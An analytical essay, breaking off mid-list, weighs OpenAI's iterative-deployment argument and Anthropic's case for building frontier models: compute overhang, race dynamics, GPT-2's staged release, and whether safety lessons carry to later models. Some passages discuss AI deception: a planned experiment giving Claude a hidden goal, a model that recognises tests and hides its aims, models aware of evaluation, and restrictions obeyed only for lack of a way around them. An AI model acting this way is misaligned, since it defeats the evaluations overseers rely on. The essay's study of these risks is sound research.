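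Continuity alone does not establish that conclusion. Even if every model is only slightly stronger than the last, a developer could study each one in the laboratory, or with a few hundred selected testers, and never sell it. OpenAI's reason for releasing its models was that safety work has to engage with reality beyond laboratory experiments. This is persuasive for misuse, since millions of users will think of things that no test team would, but less so for faults that developers could find by examining the model closely. The company also conceded that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

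Releasing AI also has side effects, which may outweigh the lessons learned. OpenAI described its release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test, in which people who expected discontinuous progress thought the release was bad for safety and people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz objected that ChatGPT's main effects had little to do with either expectation. He said it set off a rush of use and spending across the industry, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Someone can therefore believe in continuous progress and still think ChatGPT made AI more dangerous, because it shortened the time available to learn.

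OpenAI also said on the 2025 page that it might deploy a risky model in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Under the last option, the public would never use the AI, so nobody outside OpenAI would get used to it or find its faults. OpenAI would still be sharing the benefits, but most of its argument for gradual release would no longer apply.

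Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, provided developers took proper precautions and used it partly to work out when to stop. He thought the most important jumps were still to come, especially any at which existing safety methods stop working just as the model becomes able to do more damage. He argued that on an exponential curve, a developer who waits for visible effects before reacting will react too late.

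### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI used its own behaviour in 2019 as its example of discontinuous thinking. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version but gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration. In the announcement, *Better language models*, OpenAI worried that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

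OpenAI then released progressively larger versions of the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explained that the intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits. Outside researchers also studied the model between releases. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, a Cornell University analysis found that more than 70% of people who read text generated by GPT-2 thought it credible as a *New York Times* article.

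By August 2019 OpenAI had also learned that its caution could delay others only briefly. It reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. None had yet published a version of the largest size, and two teams outside OpenAI had adopted staged release for their own models, so some coordination was possible. In November OpenAI published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, partly to help people detect its output. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI explained in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

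Six years later, OpenAI described its handling of the GPT-2 release as the outsized caution of people who expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led the company's policy research, publicly disagreed. In remarks that Nolan quotes, he said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and a forerunner of it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He also said that no part of the decision depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

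The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. A text generator can be used for fake news and phishing whether AGI arrives suddenly, gradually or never. The staged release also followed the pattern OpenAI now recommends of releasing a weaker system, studying how people use it and then releasing a stronger one. OpenAI's version is partly supported by the company's hope that its test case would help developers of "future powerful models", so part of the purpose was to prepare for systems more dangerous than GPT-2. But such preparation makes sense for anyone who expects stronger systems, whether they arrive suddenly or gradually.

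Under staged release in 2019, OpenAI had already built the full GPT-2 model and withheld it while looking for evidence of harm from the smaller versions. Under the 2025 version of iterative deployment, it releases its current model to learn about one it has not yet built. GPT-2 was also an unusually easy case for gradual release, because the stages were different sizes of the same model. Later products differed from their predecessors in kind as well as size.

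Brundage cared about the history because he feared OpenAI was using it to justify a burden of proof under which the company treats concerns as alarmist and keeps releasing systems unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Mowshowitz argued that although GPT-2 turned out to do no serious harm, nobody knew that in February 2019, when critics were demanding that OpenAI immediately publish the full model, which it could not have taken back. The quoted versions of OpenAI's page also differ in how they describe the old level of caution. The version Mowshowitz quoted calls it "disproportionate", while the one Nolan quoted calls it "outsized" and adds that safety lessons come from it.

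### Starting early to avoid an overhang

Altman made a second argument in a footnote. He attached it to a sentence near the start of his essay, where he wrote that society and the developers of AGI have to figure out how to get it right. Some reposts also print the footnote in the main text, which makes it look more prominent than it was.

In the footnote he wrote that AGI could come soon or much later, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he said, thought the safest combination was short timelines, meaning an early AGI, with a slow takeoff. They expected an early AGI to make a slow takeoff more likely, because coordination would be easier and the compute overhang, the stock of computing power not yet used for AI, would be smaller. A slow takeoff gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

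The point about coordination depends on how few companies could build frontier models in 2023. Most were Western firms whose leaders took the risks seriously, and Altman observed in the same footnote that AGI seemed to need so much computing power that the world would know who was working on it. Later there might be more developers, some of them less careful. In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter thought this reasoning was possible but would help only if the leading company worked hard at coordination. The commenter thought ChatGPT had instead greatly accelerated the race. Another pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described postponing the release to reduce acceleration, which fits badly with a wish for short timelines.

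The overhang argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose the computing power available for the largest AI system grows fourfold a year, and developers either continue steadily or halt for three years and then use all the computing power available.

| Year | Computing power available | Used, without a halt | Used, with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
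| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Both paths reach 64 in the same year. Without a halt, developers get there in three fourfold steps and can study the systems at 4 and 16 along the way, whereas a halt leaves a single 64-fold step. If gradual release works because the steps are small, the halt removes that benefit, but it gives researchers three more years with the weakest system.

A fourfold rate is realistic for the recent past. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) wrote that the computing power used to train AI models had grown roughly a hundred-millionfold since 2010, or about fourfold a year. In the table, available computing power also keeps growing at that rate during a halt, but most of the growth has come from people spending more money on AI. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, a commenter on Lovely's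 article imagined a world in which investors ignore AI and computing gets cheaper by a factor of 256 over 20 years. At that rate, computing power would grow about 2.3 times in three years, so the step after the halt would be smaller than one ordinary year's step in the table.

So the danger of a halt depends on what stops. If developers stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, they will keep building data centres that they could later use for training, so the overhang would be large. It would be small if orders for AI chips also collapsed. In both cases, a long halt is riskier than a short one. Another commenter feared that capping the size of training runs for a decade or more would make it easy for a rogue group to build something far stronger than anyone else had.

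Readers of Altman's footnote disagreed about what he meant by an overhang. One thought that short timelines should make it larger. If AGI comes soon, developers will not yet have spent as much on computing as they could, so whoever finds the right method can immediately scale it up. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year pause, an AGI might run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop. Both effects are possible, but the first is worse if AGI requires one new idea, and the second if it requires more computing power.

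Some evidence suggests that an overhang existed when OpenAI began selling its models. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares the AI boom to the spread of the web in the 1990s, which was fast because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, that were also well suited to AI. Early development used up some of this overhang, as Altman's argument requires. By early 2024, according to Lovely, supply had fallen behind demand and prices had risen. From then on, adding computing power for AI mostly meant building more chips.

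### Products that pay for more chips

Successful AI products bring in revenue and investors, and the money pays for more chips. If the number of chips grew independently of these products, using the chips early would only make AI progress more gradual.

In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand AI chip manufacturing. Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one upmanship* (2024) compared this with Microsoft's value, then about $3.1 trillion. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the sum, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely asked why Altman was trying to increase the supply of chips if he believed that a compute overhang was dangerous. Lovely later commented that the article had aged well, because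 in 2025 OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals and the whole industry was investing enormous sums in data centres.

Defenders of Altman in the LessWrong discussion replied that chips are dangerous when they sit idle. One compared chips in use to a rocket burning its fuel, and idle chips to a tank of explosives. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, developers see what each larger system does as they build it, and they may find a serious fault before they have enough hardware for a superintelligence. The same commenter, who worked on AI chips, added that designers now build chips for particular kinds of AI program, so a radically different program might not run well.

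This reply shows that heavy investment doesn't have to produce a jump, but it does not show that investment makes takeoff slower. Suppose profits from early products raise the growth of computing power from fourfold to sixfold a year, and developers use all of it, so there is no overhang. After three years they have 216 times the original amount instead of 64. Progress is still continuous, but it is faster, because each year's model improves more on the last than it would have with fourfold growth.

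Installed chips could also make a later takeoff faster. Yudkowsky had worried about a discovery that suddenly makes existing hardware far more useful, and such a discovery would have a larger effect if there were more hardware. Specialised chips protect against this only if the new method is too different to run on them. A critic of Altman's defenders used two thought experiments to argue that reaching AGI sooner does not always slow the takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive sooner, but the takeoff would be extremely fast. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years, AGI would arrive later, but the speed of the takeoff would not change. Whether an early start helps therefore depends on what is holding AGI back. If it is chips, as Altman's footnote suggests, then someone who wants a slow takeoff should not make more of them.

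Altman's argument is a sound reason to use chips that will exist anyway, but not to raise money for new ones. OpenAI's products have helped raise very large sums for new chips.

### Gradual release at full speed

Alexander compared Altman's essay to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. He admitted the comparison is imperfect, since every ton of carbon does some harm, while AI may be fairly harmless until it reaches a certain level. But even harmless chatbots can shorten the time researchers have before AI reaches that level.

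He then said that a company that meant the adaptation argument literally would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, although nobody thought that society had adapted to any of these.

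OpenAI's best answer is that it does not control the pace alone. If it waited for people to adapt fully while its rivals carried on, the next system the public met might come from a rival and be a larger step. Alexander's own examples give this answer some support, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic all had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. He drew the opposite lesson, that OpenAI's speed had gained it no lasting lead and had only moved everyone forward together. The disagreement is about what the rivals would have done without ChatGPT. Early release gave the public useful practice with little downside if rivals would have built chatbots just as quickly anyway, but if ChatGPT's success persuaded them that chatbots were worth the money, the release also sped up the development that people had to adapt to.

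Alexander also reconstructed a more careful case for speed than Altman had made, in which a company moves faster now so that it has more time later. In this argument, researchers can learn more from a system near the dangerous level than from a weak one, so a year of work at that stage is more useful than a year today, and a developer with a two-year lead should save it for that stage. Using up the available computing power now might also lengthen the late stage, as the overhang argument predicts. A frightening but limited accident would then come early enough for governments to respond.

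His figures show roughly how much early research time acceleration could take away. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which he thought was an overreaction. Taken at face value, the change cut the time available from twenty years to eight. If the late stage would have lasted one year without the acceleration and lasts three with it, the early stage shrinks from nineteen years to five. Researchers would then lose fourteen early years and gain two late ones, which is worthwhile only if a late year is worth more than seven early years.

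Alexander noted that researchers studying industrial robots in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling today's AI. But the alignment researchers he had spoken to by 2023 already had more to study than they could manage, and one of them thought that the case for acceleration had been good five years earlier but no longer was. The plan also requires companies to use their lead to work on safety just when the most profitable products come within reach. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to assist it instead, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander welcomed the clause but asked who would judge those chances and who would decide which project was safety-conscious.

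### Practice and the decisive test

Altman shared a draft of the essay with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, and Soares later published his comments alongside the final text. His main objection was that releasing weak systems does not remove the "one shot" problem. He expected a sharp change at some point, almost unrelated to how a company had released its earlier products, and thought years of experience with chatbots would not make it more gradual. He also suspected that iterative deployment was a rationalization for people who enjoyed advancing AI.

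Altman changed some passages before publishing the essay. In the draft he wrote of avoiding a one-shot scenario, which he changed to minimizing such scenarios. He also wrote in the draft that safety and capability often have to advance together. Soares objected that capabilities were running far ahead, and that if they stopped growing, safety researchers would have many years of work to catch up on. In the published essay, Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Soares welcomed several of the essay's statements, but thought Altman had adjusted the wording to leave room for other views without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

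One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay had doubts about OpenAI but some sympathy for its method, for reasons that can also serve as an answer to Soares. The commenter argued that if people are likely to die because they cannot learn by trial and error in the usual way, it is reasonable to look for a way to make trial and error possible. The alternative is to work out everything from first principles, which nobody has yet managed. Another commenter, who knew the hard-takeoff arguments well and found them implausible, saw no reason for Altman to build his strategy around them.

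These comments defend learning from real systems, but they do not show that learning requires a product with millions of users. Soares pointed out that researchers can also learn by studying how a model works internally, and that they could do this for years with existing systems. Public release is most clearly useful for problems with how people use AI, and much less useful for failures that first appear when an AI is strong enough to resist correction. OpenAI's method might still help with those failures by giving researchers better tools beforehand, but only if the tools keep working on the stronger system.

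### Who has to prove what

MIRI's response to the 2025 page criticized OpenAI's reasoning from uncertainty. OpenAI had listed "embracing uncertainty" as a principle and said that it treated safety as a science, learning from deployment rather than from theory alone. MIRI objected that this treated ignorance as permission to proceed, and compared it to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer and a 1997 Mobil advertisement that promised better climate science within a decade. MIRI argued that scientists can test a theory against existing observations and have no duty to run an experiment that may kill everyone.

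The comparison is unfair in one respect, because researchers had data on people who smoked by 1954, whereas nobody has data on superintelligence. Work with real models is one of the few ways to get relevant evidence. But the author's central complaint is still valid, because OpenAI urged doubt about the arguments for danger while relying on its own belief, which it admitted was "not yet proven", that more intelligent AI could help to align superintelligence. MIRI's author answered that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably tries to solve alignment, or whether an AI able to solve it would already be able to cause a catastrophe.

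Supporters of OpenAI's plan can reasonably reply that checking alignment research may be much easier than producing it, and that a fairly narrow AI might be enough to help. If progress is continuous, each model need only help to align one slightly stronger than itself, so the first helpers can be systems too weak to be dangerous. This argument assumes that AI will be able to help with alignment before it can do irreparable harm. OpenAI's releases so far cannot show whether that is true, because no model has yet been capable of such harm.

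MIRI's author also found that OpenAI had been franker in the past. In 2023 the company said that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In 2015 Altman doubted that isolating computers and requiring human approval would stop anything except accidental errors. The 2025 page recommended secure containment and reliable fail-safes without repeating those doubts.

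The burden of proof should depend on how bad a failure could be. A company can reasonably release a chatbot that may write spam, fix problems as they appear, and ask critics for evidence of serious harm. But the developer of a system that might escape human control should supply evidence that it is safe, because nobody could repair the mistake afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that the stakes grow with the power of the system, but said only that it might limit access to risky models. It wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it would work hard to reduce them so that people could still have the benefits. The page includes no finding that would lead the company to give up building a model. OpenAI leaves the hard trade-offs to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

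## Anthropic's argument for building the models it fears

Anthropic wanted to build frontier models mainly so that researchers could gain experience with AI, rather than society as a whole, as OpenAI intended. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published the month after Altman's essay, argued that safety research makes little progress without close contact with the systems it studies, and that small models do not show the problems that matter most. It concluded that an organization that puts safety first has to work at the frontier.

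### Why the research needs frontier models

Anthropic's argument starts from the view that researchers improve their ideas by testing them against something that can prove them wrong, which for AI mostly means training models and measuring what they do. Anthropic thought that people reasoning without experiments would worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Its example came from neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Theorists long thought that training might get stuck at "local minima", settings that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. That fear proved exaggerated, while adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a network fail badly, came as a surprise.

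Anthropic acknowledged that this view of science does not by itself justify building anything large. Researchers could run their experiments on small, harmless models if those behaved enough like big ones. The company believed that they don't, because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. It added four more specific reasons:

1. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
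2. Many safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. A small model does neither well enough to show whether the method is any good.
3. The models that matter most are future ones, so researchers have to see how safety methods and properties change with size.
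4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence, and Anthropic expected that only work with large models could supply it.

These reasons differ in how close to the frontier a laboratory has to be. A large model that is a year or two old would often be enough to test debate or to measure how a property changes with size. Dangers that appear only near human level have to be studied at the frontier. If a company that does not look for deception builds the first system near that level, safety researchers who get a similar one a year later will find the problem a year late.

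Outsiders can already pay to send questions to frontier models, but Anthropic said in a footnote that this is not enough. Further training requires control of the model itself, and so does interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing by examining its internals. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an experiment that would require such control. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude with an open goal of giving helpful answers and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply the standard training method, which rewards answers that people prefer, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him not to assume a result, because training might remove simple deception just for being inefficient.

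But Hubinger's experiment mainly required the freedom to retrain a model, and a weaker model might have been enough. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic proposed to study dangerous tendencies by training them into small models, and said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. Its early interpretability results on language models also came from small ones. Anthropic could therefore have done much of its research using models well behind the frontier.

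Anthropic also moved quickly from arguing that safety research needs access to frontier models to arguing that Anthropic needs its own. Safety researchers could instead work inside existing companies, or governments could require those companies to give outside researchers access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's. If other developers do the same, safety research will depend less on owning a frontier model. Anthropic's other reason for owning models was that somebody has to build new safety methods into real systems quickly, and an organization needs experience to do that well.

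### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It divided the possibilities into three scenarios and said what it would do in each.

| Scenario | What is true in it | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption | Bring the benefits sooner, reduce near-term harms, perhaps help policymakers with the disruption |
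| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control an AI broadly more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one | Collect evidence that safety methods fail and sound the alarm, so that the world can prevent development |

Anthropic thought that if the situation were just short of the pessimistic one, developers might have to halt AI progress while everyone worked on safety. It expected its own research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios.

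It is hard to tell which scenario is real. Anthropic admitted that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If its methods worked as hoped, they would produce models that appear aligned even under very hard tests. The company conceded that such results could mean either that things were going very well or that they were about as bad as possible.

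A calculation shows why good test results help so little. Suppose the three scenarios are initially equally likely. A model passes a demanding test 90% of the time in the optimistic scenario and 50% of the time in the intermediate one. In the pessimistic scenario it also passes 90% of the time, because it recognizes the test and hides its aims. After a pass, the chances of the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios each rise from 33% to 39%. Only a test that a deceptive model would fail can distinguish the two. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, which it called a "big, risky bet", would provide such a test by letting researchers see deception inside a model that behaves perfectly.

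By 2026, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that its models may be aware of being evaluated, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

The equal odds in the calculation are close to Anthropic's own. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, the LessWrong discussion of the essay, an employee wrote that opinion within the company averaged out to a roughly even spread over the possibilities, because no real evidence yet favoured any of them. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. At that point, though, Anthropic's research was in some ways more focused on the optimistic scenarios. The employee explained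 that progress there was easier, and that raising the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30% was an efficient use of effort.

Another participant objected that the scenarios call for opposite actions. Building larger models quickly does little harm if alignment is easy, but it is very risky if alignment is nearly impossible or deception appears abruptly. This is a weakness in what Anthropic called its portfolio approach. A laboratory can divide its researchers among several projects and lose only some money on those that fail, but it cannot spread the risk of training a larger model in the same way. If the pessimistic scenario is true, the model is just as dangerous whatever the company hoped. A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, put at least a 60% chance on superintelligence being really hard to align, and added that even at 15% it would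 seem "pretty crazy" to race as Anthropic does.

Anthropic said that, under this uncertainty, it would always assume the scenario might be pessimistic unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not say what evidence would be sufficient. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the company for never explaining how it would decide to halt, while its leaders publicly expressed strong optimism about controlling AI. Anthropic later adopted capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to test results and so depend on the tests being reliable.

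### Research access and a fast takeoff

Unlike OpenAI's argument for gradual release, Anthropic's argument for building frontier models does not depend on releasing them. A laboratory with enough money could train a frontier model, study it privately and publish only its safety findings. Anthropic did something close to this with the first Claude in 2022.

Its argument also works without a slow takeoff. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected, and it thought AI's contribution to AI research could make the transition especially swift. The head of one of its safety research groups was more specific in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay that does not commit the company. The author assumed that AI able to replace people in any remote job could lead to substantially superhuman systems "within just a few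 months or years", and divided the work ahead into three periods:

- During preparation, which was still under way in 2024, staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority", subject to possibly very demanding safety rules.
- Once AI reached roughly human level, it would do much of the safety research itself. This period might end abruptly.
- Once superhuman systems were in use, a laboratory that had not already solved the main safety problems would be unlikely to recover from a major error.

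*The Checklist* takes seriously two claims from the classic picture, that the transition to superhuman AI may be too fast for people to keep up with and that there may be no second try. It treats both as reasons to be at the frontier. If AI can do useful safety research for only a few months before superhuman systems arrive, a laboratory a year behind the leader will miss that whole period.

Anthropic's strategy still depends on capability not jumping so far that it skips models strong enough to show dangerous behaviour, or to help study it, but too weak to do irreparable harm. OpenAI's strategy needs a long series of such models, with time for society to adjust to each. Anthropic could manage with a few models and much less time, because only its own researchers need to learn from them. But if an AI went from harmless to uncontrollable in a single training run, frontier research would give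 no warning, and the safety-minded laboratory might cause the disaster itself.

Society's response matters to Anthropic's plan mainly in the pessimistic scenario. The company would then have to convince governments to stop dangerous AI development by an industry that had since grown large and profitable.

### Where products come in

Anthropic sells Claude largely because frontier research is expensive. The company raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 people. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), it earmarked the 2022 money for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models. Investors provided this money before Anthropic had a product on sale, but the cost of staying at the frontier kept growing. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier,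 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that since late 2025 Anthropic had committed at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, and that it would owe the money whatever happened to its business. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so it has to keep releasing better models to pay for the ones it studies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the share prospectus that recursive self-improvement was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

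Commercial success also gives Anthropic a voice in policy. Amodei hopes the company's size will help him influence the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). In June 2025, he argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked instead for a national standard that would require developers of powerful models to publish how they test those models and reduce their dangers.

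Amodei's most distinctive argument for competing is what he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic shows that a company can adopt a responsible practice and still succeed, and market pressure then leads other developers to copy the practice. When Amodei restated the idea in November 2026, he denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example was hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

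Some outside evidence supports this. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The sequence fits Amodei's account, although they might have done so without Anthropic's example. Amodei did not expect Anthropic's influence to last by itself. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports his warning that companies' incentives for such openness might change as models became more powerful, and that a law could then become necessary.

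He was probably right to worry. A policy document is fairly cheap and helps with recruitment, so rivals have reason to copy it. Holding back a finished model for six months is expensive, and a rival usually gains more by taking the customers than by holding back its own model. The race to the top should therefore be weakest for the costly kinds of restraint, which matter most if AI is very dangerous.

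Amodei acknowledged another drawback of Anthropic's lead, which is that being ahead accelerates the field. But he also wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others along with more force. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considered this a bad trade-off, since he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He also noted Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still pull others along, though less strongly.

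Readers had raised the question of incentives from the start. In his notes *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive, partly because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. He expected the founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and thought a company claiming it would resist had to explain how.

That pressure has since grown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and each of its seven founders then held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic has some protection against this because its board must balance profit with a social mission, and a separate trust can appoint four of the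 seven directors. But the founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust.

One measure of Anthropic's priorities is how it divides its computing power. The company said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, Hindustan Times reported. The figure probably understates the effort, since some safety research needs more thought than computation, and some work that makes models more capable also makes them safer. Still, 94% is a large share to devote to other work so that safety researchers have frontier models to study.

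### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to prevent safety research from hastening the deployment of dangerous technology. The best evidence that it meant this is its treatment of the first Claude. Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to TIME, Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected holding Claude back was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

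The delay did not prevent a race, and secrecy may have helped less than Anthropic hoped. One participant in the LessWrong discussion believed that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's staff, and guessed with about 30% confidence that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The discussion contains no evidence for this guess. But merely hearing that a model works can show rivals that the same approach is worth funding.

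Another participant ranked ways of developing AI by how much they speed up everyone else. Building nothing does so the least, followed by a completely secret model, a model that competitors hear about, a model with public demonstrations, and a product on general sale. Anthropic was at the second or third of these levels in 2022 and has since moved to the last. Published safety research can also speed up AI development. Stanford researchers designed Hyena, a type of network meant to handle long texts with much less computation, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it.

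Some people had expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind the leaders. A participant in the discussion reported being told by an employee that the company wanted to be near the front for the sake of its research, but not at the very front, to avoid encouraging racing. The Effective Altruism Forum post claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the same impression and never clearly acknowledged a change. These reports are second-hand, and Anthropic made no such promise in its 2023 essay, where it said only that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It did not stay behind. By some measures Claude 3 was the most capable public system when it appeared in March 2024, and in the autumn of 2026 Mowshowitz judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be clearly the best model available.

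As with ChatGPT, the effect on the pace depends on what rivals would have done otherwise, and OpenAI and Google would probably have raced each other anyway. But an additional strong competitor gives every other company less time before it loses customers, and Anthropic probably could not lead the market without having that effect. The 2022 decision is also limited evidence of the company's present restraint, because it then had about 50 employees and no product to protect. A better recent example is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting access, but it had still built the model, and rivals knew about it.

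### Learning from surprises

A participant in the LessWrong discussion challenged the research argument. Anthropic wants to build larger models partly because they behave in ways that nobody can foresee from smaller ones. But a laboratory that can't foresee how its next model will behave can't know beforehand that it will survive the result. The participant gave the example of three-digit addition, where models get almost none of the answers right until a slight increase in size raises their accuracy to about 80%. A dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly. Amodei had said in an interview that nobody knew why accuracy jumps like this, and had compared specific abilities to the weather on a particular day, which is much harder to predict than average weather.

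The participant accepted, for the sake of argument, that progress on alignment requires experiments, but still thought Anthropic should stop building larger models for a while. It could first try to explain how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and show that it could understand and control the systems it already had.

An Anthropic employee gave a partial reply when answering someone else, who had asked whether deception might appear at some level of ability with no sign of it in slightly weaker models. The employee agreed that abrupt changes in safety were very possible, but said the company tended to expect "a bit of continuity", because even changes that look abrupt usually take place over something like a tenfold increase in computation. The employee did not claim to be very confident of this and mentioned that some changes happen quite fast during the training of a single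 model.

Whether a tenfold range gives enough warning depends on how much computation increases from one model to the next. In 2023 Anthropic expected the computation used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a developer that trained a somewhat larger model every four months would see about five stages of the change. But Anthropic also estimated that GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2 mostly because it used about 250 times as much computation. Across a gap that large, an ability could be absent in one model and fully developed in the next, leaving researchers no intermediate stage to study.

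The employee's reply therefore depends on the developer's willingness to take small steps and to pause after each one long enough to understand it. Anthropic can choose the size of its steps, but its competitors and its need for new products limit how long it can pause. Researchers also have to notice a new ability before they can learn from it. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus that training can give a model unexpected abilities, which people might discover only after the model is in use.

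## Whether lessons from one model hold for the next

OpenAI releases models partly to learn how to handle stronger ones, and Anthropic builds them partly for the same reason. Both companies therefore rely on what they observe and fix in today's model to predict how the next one will behave in real use, closely enough that people can notice and survive any remaining failures.

The premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next allows a developer to be wrong many times, provided each mistake is small. Some lessons also last longer than others. A measured rate of lying describes only the model tested, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also catch faults in the next model, even quite different ones.

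### How the premise can fail

Transfer can break down in three ways:

1. A new ability changes behaviour. A model may respect a restriction only because it cannot find a way past it, so its good record is no guide to a successor that can.
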